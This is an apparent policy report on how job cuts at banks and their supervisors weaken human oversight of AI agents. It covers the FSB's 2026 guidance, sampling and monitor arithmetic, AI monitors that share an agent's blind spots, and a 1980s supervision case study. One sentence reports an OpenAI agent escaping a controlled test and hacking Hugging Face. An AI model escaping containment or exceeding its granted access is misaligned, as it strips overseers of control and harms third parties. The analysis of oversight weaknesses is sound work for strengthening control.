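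There is an economic argument for stepping in early. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyber attacks, institutions that can infect one another spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to the others. The same reasoning might apply to overseers. A bank that stops a faulty agent before it sends bad payments protects the banks that would have received them, but it alone pays for the staff who do this. Nagaraj and Lee's result concerns prevention built into the systems, so it doesn't show that hiring more reviewers is the right response.

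Employees often get to comment on a cut before bank supervisors have formal grounds to act. EU law requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority. That authority deals with employment and doesn't examine whether the bank can still check its AI. European banks and unions agreed in 2024 to keep people "at the center of work organisation". Unions know which teams check the AI, but a bank supervisor would have to separate their warnings about lost control from ordinary bargaining.

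A supervisor that wanted to object early would need measurements from before the job cuts. It could ask a bank to report how many planted errors its reviewers catch and how long they spend on each case, then require the same figures after the staff have left. The EBA's requirement for an adequate number of qualified staff seems broad enough to support such a request. A US examiner could ask for the same figures, but poor results would not in themselves breach SR 26-2 or the OCC's framework.

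## The Financial Stability Board's 2026 guidance and the use of AI to monitor AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has advised banks to check how well their overseers work, although it can't require them to. Its *Sound Practices*, published as a draft in June 2026 and in final form in October, cover the oversight of AI agents in more detail than most binding rules. In the draft, the FSB accepted that people can't monitor agents in real time once a bank uses them on a large scale. AI would then have to do some of the monitoring, which may appeal to a bank that is short of overseers.

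### From the June draft to the October text

The draft of 10 June described 12 practices, from board strategy to the management of suppliers. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the work (FSB, 2026). In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they had already adopted AI agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots (Khaleej Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026).

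The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 respondents. Most are financial firms, trade associations, or companies that sell technology or advice. None is obviously a trade union, so bank staff seem to have had little say.

The final text followed on 15 October. The FSB had strengthened its advice on agents because of the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks they pose, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Policymakers had also become more worried after an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, describes several of the practices in the final version.

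| | June draft | October text, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Skills (practice 4) | Banks adapt their oversight and capabilities as AI evolves | The same aim, using what banks learn from running AI |
| Human oversight (practice 10) | Depends on a use's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | The same factors, with more intensive oversight "critical" for higher-risk uses |
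| Approval of agents' actions | Suggested for high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
| Agents as staff | Banks treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Withdrawn |
| Job cuts | Absent from the advice on skills, resources and oversight | No mention reported |

The change on approvals is mostly one of emphasis, because the draft already listed them among many possible steps. The FSB described the draft as a menu that banks could choose from according to their size and the risk of each use. In its briefing *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expected the practices to influence supervisors.

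The phrase "synthetic employees" came from a suggestion that banks with many agents adapt their personnel controls to cover them. This makes some sense, because a new employee gets a manager, a defined role and access only to the systems she needs, and the draft recommended similar limits for agents. But some of the ways managers judge people don't work for agents. An agent may handle hard cases well and then fail an easy one, which a manager wouldn't usually expect of a clerk. The final text drops the phrase and warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS also quotes a warning that agents' behaviour can change when they get new tools or prompts. Dropping the phrase makes it harder for a bank to argue that its agents count towards an adequate number of control staff.

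### Training in AI and the silence on job cuts

Under the draft's fourth practice, banks would train all staff to recognise automation errors and over-reliance. Validators, risk managers, auditors and compliance teams would learn about specific problems such as model drift, a change in a model's performance over time. Board members would learn enough to make informed decisions, and banks would use lessons from incidents and near misses in later training. Under the first practice, boards would provide the necessary skills and resources, including in control functions.

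Nearly all of this training is about AI. It could help a loan officer understand why a model has become less accurate, but it wouldn't preserve her ability to judge a loan without one. In one case study, some large financial groups came closer to doing so by running AI "bootcamps" to produce "hybrid" professionals who know both their own field and AI. A bank can train such professionals only while it still employs people who know the field.

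The draft's advice on skills, resources and oversight doesn't mention job cuts, and neither do press accounts of the final text. The FSB does list lower costs and less reliance on call centres among AI's benefits. It wants boards to reassess their resources periodically, as AI spreads into critical operations and as technology or the law changes, but it doesn't list large staff cuts as a reason to do so. A board could therefore follow the advice without asking whether redundancies had removed the people who oversee its AI.

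The FSB also recommends that banks document who is responsible for overseeing each system at each stage of its life, and that people who didn't design a system monitor it after release. The recommendation has a different purpose, but before dismissing anyone, a bank could use this record to check which systems would lose their overseers.

### Six forms of human oversight

The draft describes six common forms of oversight, which a bank can combine. The table's right-hand column adds what each would require of the bank's staff.

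| Form | How it works | What it requires of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision, for example on health insurance claims | Enough reviewers for the whole volume |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary, for example when a chatbot's customer becomes frustrated | The ability to take over a case midway |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor other AI, for example by raising alerts | The ability to tell real alerts from false ones |
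| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Senior staff who know the business |
| Kill switch | People stop or restrict the AI, or move its work back to staff in stages | Authority to stop it, and people who can do the work |
| Contestability | Customers appeal, for example against a refused loan | Someone who can decide the case afresh |

These forms of oversight need very different numbers of people. One executive could set the limits for a hundred agents and call this human-in-command, while human-in-the-loop review of the same agents might take hundreds of staff. A bank that says it has "human oversight" has therefore disclosed very little about how many people are doing it.

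A bank can easily install a kill switch, but the switch may not work when the bank needs it. Stephen T, who responded to the draft as an individual, wanted the final text to call for tested deactivation where AI is material or high-risk, to turn an aspiration into "an examinable control". A proper test would also show whether staff could handle the work after the agent stopped.

### Ability, authority and incentive

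The FSB considers oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". This standard is close to the American idea of effective challenge, but it covers anyone who oversees AI.

An analyst who checks payments that an AI agent proposes has the ability to intervene if she can recognise a bad payment from the information in front of her. She has the authority if she can stop the payment without first persuading a manager who wants the queue cleared. Her incentive depends on how the bank judges her work. If the bank counts the payments she clears each hour, every objection lowers her score. The draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions instead.

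If any one of these is missing, the other two can be ineffective. More training won't help an analyst whose bonus depends on speed, and many of TD Bank's overseers had ability without authority. The test is less useful for judging whether a bank has enough staff. Unless "ability" includes having enough time, three analysts may each pass the test and still have ten people's work to do.

In a case study in the draft, an unnamed bank postponed a machine-learning model it was building for its trading business and kept its existing non-AI model. The bank had expected the new model to perform better, but tests showed that it didn't do so consistently and that its training data didn't represent the data it would be used on. The new model was also harder to assess. Somebody at the bank evidently had the skill to find these problems and enough influence to get the bank to act on them.

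### What override rates can reveal

The draft advises banks to record when people override AI, look for patterns, and use them to improve both the AI and the oversight. Banks should also investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping. Frequent overrides also need attention because they may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

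A reviewer who never overrides an agent may be inattentive, or the agent may have made no mistakes. How quickly a bank can tell depends on the agent's error rate. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error has only about a 5% chance of going through 300 recommendations without an override. At three minutes each, those reviews take just over two seven-hour working days. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the reviewer would have to go through about 30,000 recommendations for the chance to fall that low, which would take more than 200 working days.

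Override rates therefore take longer to reveal rubber-stamping when the agent is good than when it is poor, and reviewers are most likely to stop paying attention to a good one. A bank could speed up the test by planting errors. It should not set a target for overrides, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

### Reviewing 200,000 agent actions a day

An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them, which is partly why the FSB thinks real-time human monitoring becomes impractical at scale. A hypothetical bank shows how many people it could take. Suppose the bank's agents take 200,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review one:

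200,000 × 3 minutes = 10,000 hours, or about 1,430 people working seven hours each.

That is almost as many people as the 1,500 whose jobs Nordea plans to cut. If the bank reviews a random 2% of the actions instead, it needs about 29 people.

If one action in 10,000 is wrong, there are 20 errors a day. A sample of 4,000 then has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.9999^4,000) of containing at least one. If the reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 18%.

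| What the bank reviews | Share of errors reviewers recognise | Reviewers | Errors found per day, on average | Chance of finding at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of actions | All | 29 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 2% of actions | Half | 29 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 4% of actions | Half | 57 | 0.4 | 33% |
| All actions | Half | 1,430 | 10 | Practically 100% |

By these figures, the bank can make up for the missing skill by doubling its reviewers, but only if they miss errors at random, so that one may spot what another overlooks. Reviewers who have never done the work by hand may all miss the same kinds of error. Suppose the bank hired 2,860 people and had two of them review every action separately. About five errors a day would get past both if they missed errors at random, but ten would if they all lacked the same knowledge, and adding a third reviewer wouldn't reduce that number.

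A 2% sample is mainly useful as a warning, because even perfect reviewers would catch only 2% of the errors. If a new fault raised the error rate to one in 1,000, reviewers who recognise every error would have a 98% chance of finding one on the first day, and those who recognise half would have an 86% chance. Even mediocre reviewers would therefore probably detect a large fault quickly, but small faults can go unnoticed for some time.

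The approval triggers in the October text could do much better than random sampling. Suppose the bank can identify the riskiest 1% of actions, and these contain half of the errors. About 14 people could review those 2,000 actions each day and would see ten errors before any money left the bank. The bank would need people who know its business to choose the triggers, and it would still need a random sample to find errors that the triggers miss.

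### The case for AI monitors

An AI monitor could read all 200,000 actions. The FSB wrote in June that it may in some cases take another AI system to monitor agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* presented this as the direction banks were heading, which is a little stronger than the FSB's wording.

Suppose the monitor flags 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound actions. People would receive about 2,020 flags a day, of which 19 would be real errors. About 14 people could review the flags, and if they recognised every error they would find 19 a day. That is nearly 50 times as many as the 29 people checking the random sample would find.

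The monitor could also be much cheaper than full human review. If each check cost one cent and each reviewer cost $200 a day (these prices are invented too), checking everything would cost $2,000 a day with the monitor, compared with $286,000 for 1,430 people. A fixed monitor is also consistent. If the bank discovered a new kind of error, it could update the monitor and rerun it on the past month's four million actions, which no team of people could do.

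AI can also let people oversee rules instead of single cases. In another of the draft's case studies, a large international bank already had AI that monitored more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. The bank added an agent that looks for new patterns and proposes rules to detect them. Its fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and it helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. Losses can fall for other reasons, and the case study doesn't compare the bank with similar ones. Still, one approved rule can apply to a huge number of payments, so each decision an analyst makes affects far more payments than it would if she reviewed them one at a time.

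Some firms that stand to gain from AI supported the FSB's work. JPMorgan Chase said it was "strongly aligned" with the FSB's approach. The bank has plans for agents that can run on their own for hours, although its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has said that longer-running ones aren't ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker. The consultancy Moorhouse agreed in its *Response to Consultation* that AI improves efficiency and risk management. This general support suggests that banks will want to use more of the agents that need monitoring, but it isn't evidence that AI can monitor them effectively.

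### Errors that the agent and the monitor share

The figure of 19 errors a day depends on the monitor's 95% rate holding for the agent's mistakes. The rate may be lower for some mistakes, especially if both systems use the same underlying model. For example, an agent might misread a customer's file as showing that a refund hasn't gone out, and pay it again. A monitor built on the same model could misread the file the same way and miss the error.

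Suppose 8 of the 20 daily errors come from a misreading that the monitor also makes. It flags none of those and about 11 of the other 12, so about nine errors a day go undetected instead of one. The bank's reports could still look good, because reviewers would confirm 11 real errors a day and nobody would know about the rest.

To find the errors that the monitor missed, people have to sample the actions it did not flag. Checking a 2% sample takes about 28 people. Over 20 working days, reviewers who recognise every error would find three or four on average, compared with fewer than one if the monitor worked as expected. Reviewers who recognise half of the errors would find one or two on average, with about an 18% chance of finding none. Reviewers who had learned the work mainly from the AI's output might share its misreading and never find any.

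With the monitor, the bank therefore needs about 42 people instead of 1,430, with 14 to review the flags and 28 to review the sample. AI monitors could greatly reduce a shortage of staff, but they would help much less with a shortage of skill, because the smaller team has to catch the errors that both AI systems missed.

A bank can reduce the overlap by choosing a monitor that works differently from the agent. A simple rule that blocks a second refund for the same purchase would catch the error in the example without AI. For performance tests, the FSB similarly thinks a comparison with another model is most helpful when that model uses different data or methods. Buying from a second supplier may not be enough, since both products could be built on the same model.

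Many banks might also buy the same monitor and so miss the same errors. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter regulation, called the FSB's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution" in its *Response to Consultation*, but also raised objections. A bank that tests only its own monitor cannot tell how many other banks share that monitor's weaknesses.

### People who judge the monitor and answer for it

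Someone has to decide how sensitive the monitor should be. A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false flags, which means less work for reviewers, but it usually misses more errors. The cost of reviewing false flags is much easier to see than the cost of missed errors, so a bank faces the same pressure to reduce alerts that TD Bank did. To resist it, the bank needs people who can estimate what the missed errors would cost.

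The reviewers' work may become harder too. In the example, only about one flag in 106 marks a real error, so reviewers may come to dismiss flags the way Citigroup's traders dismissed warnings. They would also see few ordinary actions unless the bank had them take turns reviewing the random sample.

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing, as Citigroup's control against duplicate orders did. A second AI system could watch the monitor, but at some point a person has to check the results against evidence that didn't come from AI.

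The FSB wrote in the draft that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. An executive responsible for an AI monitor will usually have to rely on specialists to say when it is unreliable. If those specialists have left, the executive is still accountable but much less likely to prevent a failure.

Outside assessors could do some of this work. EthicAI, a British company that assesses AI, argued in its *Response to Consultation* that independent assessors have a different view from banks and their suppliers. EthicAI would benefit if banks bought more assessments, but a small bank that can't afford 28 people for a random sample might well need the help. An assessor could supply knowledge of AI and some independence. It would know less about the bank's customers and systems, so someone at the bank would still have to explain what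 a normal payment looks like.

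## Staff cuts at the public supervisors of banks

A public supervisor may still find a fault that a bank's staff and its AI monitors both miss. But since the start of 2025, the three main American bank supervisors and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority have all cut staff or announced plans to, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How many people four authorities are losing

The FDIC had just over 5,000 employees on 1 January 2026, 20% fewer than a year earlier, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). Of those who left, 593 took a resignation offer open to employees across the federal government, and 289 accepted early retirement or a payment to leave. Most of the other 481 left through ordinary turnover. Presidential directives also froze hiring, then limited it to one hire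 for every four departures. The FDIC said it had looked for savings "without sacrificing the agency's ability to fulfill its statutory mission", according to Reg Report's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025).

The OCC's cuts began in early 2025, when it dismissed 76 probationary employees and another 140 took the same resignation offer, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OCC Sheds 140 Employees in Trump Buyout as Terminations Loom*. The OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* gives 3,482 full-time posts for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and an estimated 2,767 for the following year. The OCC had planned a deeper cut, to 2,571, in an earlier budget. In June 2026 it offered staff more buyouts after a review of its operations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials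 Depart* (2026). The agency is also choosing to supervise less. It has made reducing regulatory burden one of its priorities and dropped fixed examination requirements for community banks.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff in late October 2025 that she wanted to shrink the supervision and regulation division by 30% by the end of 2026. Banking Dive, which saw the memo, reported that she hoped to do this mainly through attrition, retirements and payments to staff who leave voluntarily. She also wanted a flatter organisation, according to Native Finance's *Federal Reserve Reducing Bank Supervision Staff By 30 Percent* (2025). The Federal Reserve was already planning to cut its whole workforce by about 10%, in line with President Trump's efforts to streamline the government, according to Reuters. The 30% target covers only the division in Washington,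 and most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for its twelve regional banks.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the only one of the four to link its cuts to technology. In its business plan for the year from March 2026, it said it would cut about 140 posts to help pay for new systems and data (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026). The Financial Times put the number at about 150 and said the savings would fund technology including AI, according to Traders Union's *UK banking regulator flags AI cyber risk as top threat for lenders*. Part of the money will replace obsolete systems, and the PRA doesn't claim that AI already does the departing staff's work. It is losing 9% of its posts, but its budget falls by only 1%.

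| Authority | Staff before | Staff after | Fall | Kind of figure | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | Over 6,300 | Just over 5,000 | 20% | Count | Federal cuts, fewer examinations |
| OCC | 3,482 | 2,767 | 21% | Estimate | Federal cuts, less regulation |
| Federal Reserve's supervision division | 500 | About 350 | 30% | Target for end of 2026 | Efficiency, flatter organisation |
| PRA | 1,527 | 1,385 | 9% | Budget | Money for technology and data |

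### Which staff leave and which banks get less attention

The authorities rely heavily on voluntary departures to cut staff, so they risk losing experienced people, as banks do when they shrink through early retirement. At the FDIC, another 797 employees could retire in 2026, about 17% of those who remained in February. New examiners train for three years, so a recruit who starts in 2027 would finish in 2030, the year by which Standard Chartered plans to complete its job cuts.

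An employer can limit this loss by refusing some of the people who want to leave. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, received 712 applications for a voluntary exit scheme and let 446 people leave, according to FStech's *Bank of England to lose nearly 450 staff in overhaul*. By contrast, some teams at the OCC were losing well over two-thirds of their staff, according to sources cited in Risk.net's *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry*. If one of those teams examined banks' computer systems or models, the agency's 21% average would greatly understate the loss of AI oversight.

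The FDIC also plans fewer targeted reviews and fewer dedicated examiners at banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. Banks of this size mostly fall outside the new American guidance on models, so they may get less guidance and less scrutiny as they adopt AI.

There are reasonable arguments for a smaller supervisory staff. The number of banks is falling, and the FDIC says it will still have enough examiners to carry out every full examination the law requires. In September 2025, 98% of the banks under the OCC were well capitalised. However, capital ratios measure whether a bank can absorb losses, not whether anyone there understands its AI. Former regulators warned that the Federal Reserve's plan could make the division less efficient, according to Central Banking's *Bowman’s Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) objected that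 the cuts came while regulators were also "tying supervisors' hands".

### What supervisors know about AI

An authority with enough examiners may still lack people who can judge a bank's AI. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and regulators, 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI suppliers across 151 countries. Only two in ten of the authorities reported advanced use of AI, and financial firms were adopting it at more than twice their rate, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026).

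Only 24% of the authorities (about 31) collected data on how the firms they supervise use AI, and another 43% had no plans to start within two years. An authority that doesn't know which banks use AI is unlikely to ask soon how many planted errors those banks' reviewers catch.

In a separate Cambridge SupTech Lab survey of 148 supervisors, published in December 2025, 54% said they lacked the ability to assess or oversee AI tools and models, according to an S&P Global article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues. Only 2% of the supervisors had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it.

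Both surveys rely on what authorities reported about themselves. They also give a small country's central bank the same weight as the Federal Reserve, so they probably understate how well equipped the largest supervisors are. Some of the article's co-authors are from a company that runs a platform for government technology, which could benefit if authorities bought more of that technology. An authority can also use generative AI without being able to examine it, and an examiner could find a serious flaw in a bank's credit model with ordinary statistics and the loan files.

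Detailed rules could partly make up for a lack of skill, because an examiner can check a clear requirement without fully understanding the technology. But Sam Woods, then the PRA's outgoing chief executive, told the Financial Times that regulating banks' use of AI wasn't plausible while it was changing so fast. He said he would start to worry when banks used it for crucial decisions on capital and risk, rather than for customer service or fighting financial crime. Much of the control work that banks are automating is in financial crime, so supervisors may be slow to examine it.

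### A savings-bank supervisor that moved to Dallas

The closest evidence on what happens when a supervisor loses staff comes from the United States in the 1980s. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings and loan associations, savings banks that mostly lent to home buyers. Their 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, describes the case in detail.

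Twelve regional offices supervised these savings banks. In September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice, mainly because Dallas had better transport links. Thirty-seven of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who remained were field supervisors, and they split almost 500 savings banks between them. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three.

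Most of the people who left were supervisors, who judged the quality of a savings bank's loans and managers and pressed its directors to fix problems. Examiners, who worked for the national board in Washington, checked whether the bank's accounts followed the rules. Most of them stayed, but the move disrupted their work. Examinations per savings bank fell by 28%, and many of those still carried out lasted only part of a day instead of several days.

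The office struggled to replace the people it had lost. Before the move, its president had warned that skills such as supervision were "not routinely available in any job market". The government then ordered staff reductions, which discouraged recruitment, and the share of examiners who were trainees rose to about twice the national average. Supervision didn't return to normal for about two years.

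Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered savings banks in the district with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. Their method subtracts one change from another:

effect = change in risky investments in the district − change in risky investments elsewhere.

For example, if the share of risky investments rose by 6 percentage points in the district and 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 points. Risky investments meant commercial property, construction loans and stakes in subsidiaries allowed to do business that the savings banks could not. Before the move, the share of risky investments had followed similar trends in the district and elsewhere.

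The move raised that share by 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. If an extra 7% of a savings bank's assets had lost half their value, the loss would have been 3.5% of its assets, roughly the average bank's entire regulatory capital at the time. Savings banks in the district also grew 15% to 21% faster than others. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting items that made the ratios look better. Without those items, their capital ratios fell by about one percentage point relative to savings banks elsewhere.

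Kandrac and Schlusche estimated that the loss of supervision led to about 24 extra failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund. They measured how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure elsewhere, then applied the results to the extra risk in the district. They didn't count the district's failures directly because a bank's failure date depends partly on when supervisors close it. The figure is therefore much less certain than the rise in risky investments. Savings banks that failed in the district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been short of capital a year earlier, which indicates that supervisors were slower to close them.

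Several checks make a strong case that the lack of supervision caused the rise in risk. All the affected savings banks were in one district, so something else there could have been the cause, most obviously the oil industry, which was important in Texas and Louisiana. But savings banks in Arkansas, which had little oil, took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and leaving out Texas hardly changed the results. Ordinary commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such increase. The rise in risk also stopped in early 1986, when the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks.

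### What the study says about overseeing AI

The study supports the claim that losing experienced overseers can do harm even if the rules stay the same and much of the routine checking continues. It is better evidence about public supervisors than about a bank's own overseers, because the harm came from managers who took more risk when fewer people were watching. Managers today might likewise release AI faster, or cut more control staff, if they expected fewer examinations. Losing an overseer doesn't make a credit model take more risk in the same way. Fewer of the model's mistakes may be found, but the study didn't measure that.

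Supervising banks' use of AI also requires different knowledge from supervising their property lending, and problems can develop faster. A supervisor in 1984 could visit a half-empty office development and ask who would rent it, and the loan for it might take years to go bad. AI agents can act too fast for an examiner to step in, so the examiner has to judge beforehand whether the bank's own staff and controls could stop them.

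The Dallas office lost over three-quarters of its supervision staff almost at once, soon after Congress had let savings banks into unfamiliar kinds of lending. Today's authorities are losing between a tenth and a third, mostly over a year or more. A study of a loss as severe as Dallas's can't show whether a 20% cut would do proportionate harm, very little or none. The closest current parallel is probably an individual OCC team that has lost two-thirds of its people.

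The 250 visiting staff halted the rise in risk without knowing the local savings banks, so general experience can apparently make up for some lost local knowledge. But they came from districts that could still spare them. The FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve are all cutting staff at once, so an authority that runs short might have nobody to borrow from.

### Whether better tools can replace examiners

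There is some evidence that AI can help supervisors do more work with fewer people. One central bank told Fernández and colleagues that an AI agent had cut the time needed to review a bank's risks from a week to less than a day, and could find problems that people might miss. Italy's market regulator cut the time needed to check companies' environmental claims about their bonds from four hours to ten minutes. The PRA is building dashboards and automated analysis for its supervisors.

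How many examiners such a tool could replace depends on how much of their time the task takes up. If an examiner spends a share *f* of her time on a task and the tool makes it *s* times faster, then

share of her time saved = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

Cutting a review from five working days to one makes *s* equal to 5. To make up for a 20% staff cut, such reviews would have to take up 25% of examiners' time. If they take up 10%, the tool saves only 8% of examiners' time. The saving is smaller still if someone checks the agent's work, and an examiner prone to automation bias may not check it well.

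Staff can also leave faster than an authority can build new systems. The PRA had already cut 55 posts, or 4%, in the year to February 2026. The committee that runs it judged its resources adequate for that year, which ended before the larger cut. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) also reported that the wider overhaul of the Bank of England's technology would continue to slow some of the PRA's data projects.

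The OCC seems to be putting little of the money it saves on staff into technology. Its budget estimates show spending on personnel falling by about $195 million between fiscal 2025 and 2027, while spending on equipment and its maintenance rises by about $26 million. The estimates don't show how much of that is for AI.

Tools that analyse what banks report would also have worked poorly in Dallas, where the reported capital ratios improved as the savings banks became weaker. A good system might have flagged the unusual accounting items or the rapid growth, but someone would still have had to visit each savings bank, judge its loans and persuade its directors to stop making them.

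## Cyber attacks, shared suppliers and the ability to work without AI

In 2026 banking supervisors began asking banks how they would keep operating if attackers broke into their systems, a supplier failed or an AI system had to stop. The answer depends partly on staff, because an AI system's work is delayed when it stops unless people do that work instead.

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board named four ways AI could make the financial system more fragile. A shortage of people able to oversee it would worsen all four, but only at certain steps.

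| Vulnerability | Where a skilled person matters | Where one makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Keeping essential services running while the supplier is down | Repairing the supplier's own system |
| Correlated behaviour | Noticing that a model is reacting to bad data | Stopping a sell-off that takes seconds |
| Cyber risk | Choosing which weaknesses to fix first, and restoring systems afterwards | Blocking an automated attack as it happens |
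| Model risk | Testing a model before release and investigating odd results | Looking at single decisions for a bias that shows only in bulk |

### When many banks share a supplier

Supplier failures have recently caused euro-zone banks more trouble than criminals have. According to ECB figures in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), around a fifth of cyber incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 began at a supplier. Malicious acts made up a relatively small share of the major incidents.

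Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) give a well-known example in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that brought down millions of Windows computers, and somebody had to repair each one by hand. A bank's staff could do little to prevent the failure, but how soon the bank reopened depended partly on how many technicians it had.

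AI may create the same kind of dependence. Thousands of companies use AI models from a very small number of providers. Most of the leading providers are outside the European Union, which the ESRB considers a political as well as a technical risk. A bank can hire contractors to help if only its own AI fails, but if a supplier's model fails at forty banks on the same morning, they will all want the same contractors. Any AI monitor that runs on the supplier's model will stop too.

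When banks share a supplier, one bank's overseers can also protect the others. Suppose forty banks buy the same credit model, which has a hidden fault that each bank has a 5% chance of finding if it tests the model. If all forty test it independently, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) that at least one will find the fault and can warn the supplier. If thirty cut their validators and trust the supplier's own tests, the chance falls to 40%. Those thirty banks have little reason to keep testing for the others' benefit.

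But large suppliers can also make a bank safer. The ECB pointed out that they often have privileged access to the AI models with the strongest cyber abilities and know how to use them. A small bank with three security specialists is probably better protected with such a supplier than without one. It would have fewer failures of its own, but would be exposed to the rare failures that affect all the supplier's customers.

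### Over-reliance and models that react alike

Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven features of AI that could add to systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system. The first four, in order, are the difficulty of monitoring AI, dependence on a few providers, the use of similar models and over-reliance on AI.

They argue that if a model's recommendations beat people's in good times, the bank comes to rely on it too much, takes more risk and gives it tasks on which nobody has tested it. The model has learned from data with few crises, so it may underestimate how bad losses can get, and the bank finds this out only when a crisis comes.

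Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued with colleagues in 2022 that AI is good at managing exogenous risk, which comes from outside the financial system. AI copes well with this risk because there are many repeated events to learn from and the objective is clear. Card fraud is close to this kind of risk. Endogenous risk comes from how people and firms react to each other, as when everybody sells because everybody else is selling. Such episodes are rare, and each one changes how people behave in the next. AI's success in handling millions of card payments is therefore not a good reason for a bank to let it steer the bank through a crisis.

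Job cuts could strengthen this effect. After several good years, the people who doubt the model look like an unnecessary cost. Many of those who worked through the 2008 crisis are probably also nearing the age when banks offer early retirement.

If many banks use the same model or data, one flaw or corrupt update can make them all fail together. Traditional stress tests can miss this because they look at which banks owe each other money.

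It is less clear that more overseers would help here, because people are also fairly uniform. Cecchetti and colleagues admit that risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers of risk management systems already had more than half the market. Incentives are also a problem. If a trader sees that her bank's model recommends selling a bond, and knows that twenty other banks have the same model, her bank does best to sell before they do. Her skill then protects the bank, but the early sale makes the fall in the market worse.

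She would be more useful if the model were wrong. If a faulty price feed halved the bond's value in all twenty-one models, she could discover the error with one call to a dealer, provided she had time to make it. In the flash crash of May 2010, automated trading moved prices faster than people could follow. Prices soon recovered and the damage was limited, but Cecchetti and colleagues fear that AI could make other parts of the financial system react just as fast. They therefore propose stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

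### The ECB's July letter

The most detailed supervisory demand of 2026 concerned cyber attacks. On 7 July Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises to submit an action plan by 31 October (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). She warned that AI can find weaknesses in software and write working attacks at unprecedented speed, which leaves banks less time to fix a weakness after it is found. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) refers to a collapse of "defensive time buffers".

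The plans had to cover faster repairs, better monitoring, checks on suppliers, the replacement of old systems, and recovery after an attack. Buch suggested exercises in which attacks come quickly and in large numbers, destroy data or disable a cloud service.

To fix a weakness with an update, staff have to find every system that uses the faulty software, test the new version, choose when to install it and check afterwards that everything still works. A rushed installation can do more harm than the weakness, as Knight Capital's missed server showed. Buch expects updates to arrive more often and in greater numbers, and wrote that this requires IT departments "to be adequately staffed". She also told boards to assess whether their IT staffing and budgets are sufficient.

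This letter is one of the few supervisory texts on AI to discuss staff numbers, and it could be awkward for a bank that is cutting developers, as Barclays is. But it concerns IT staff and does not mention the payment clerks, loan officers and compliance analysts who would have to do an AI system's work if it stopped.

The ECB recognised that people who know a bank's systems are scarce. It postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so banks could concentrate on their defences. It also offered to consider adjusting inspections and other supervisory work.

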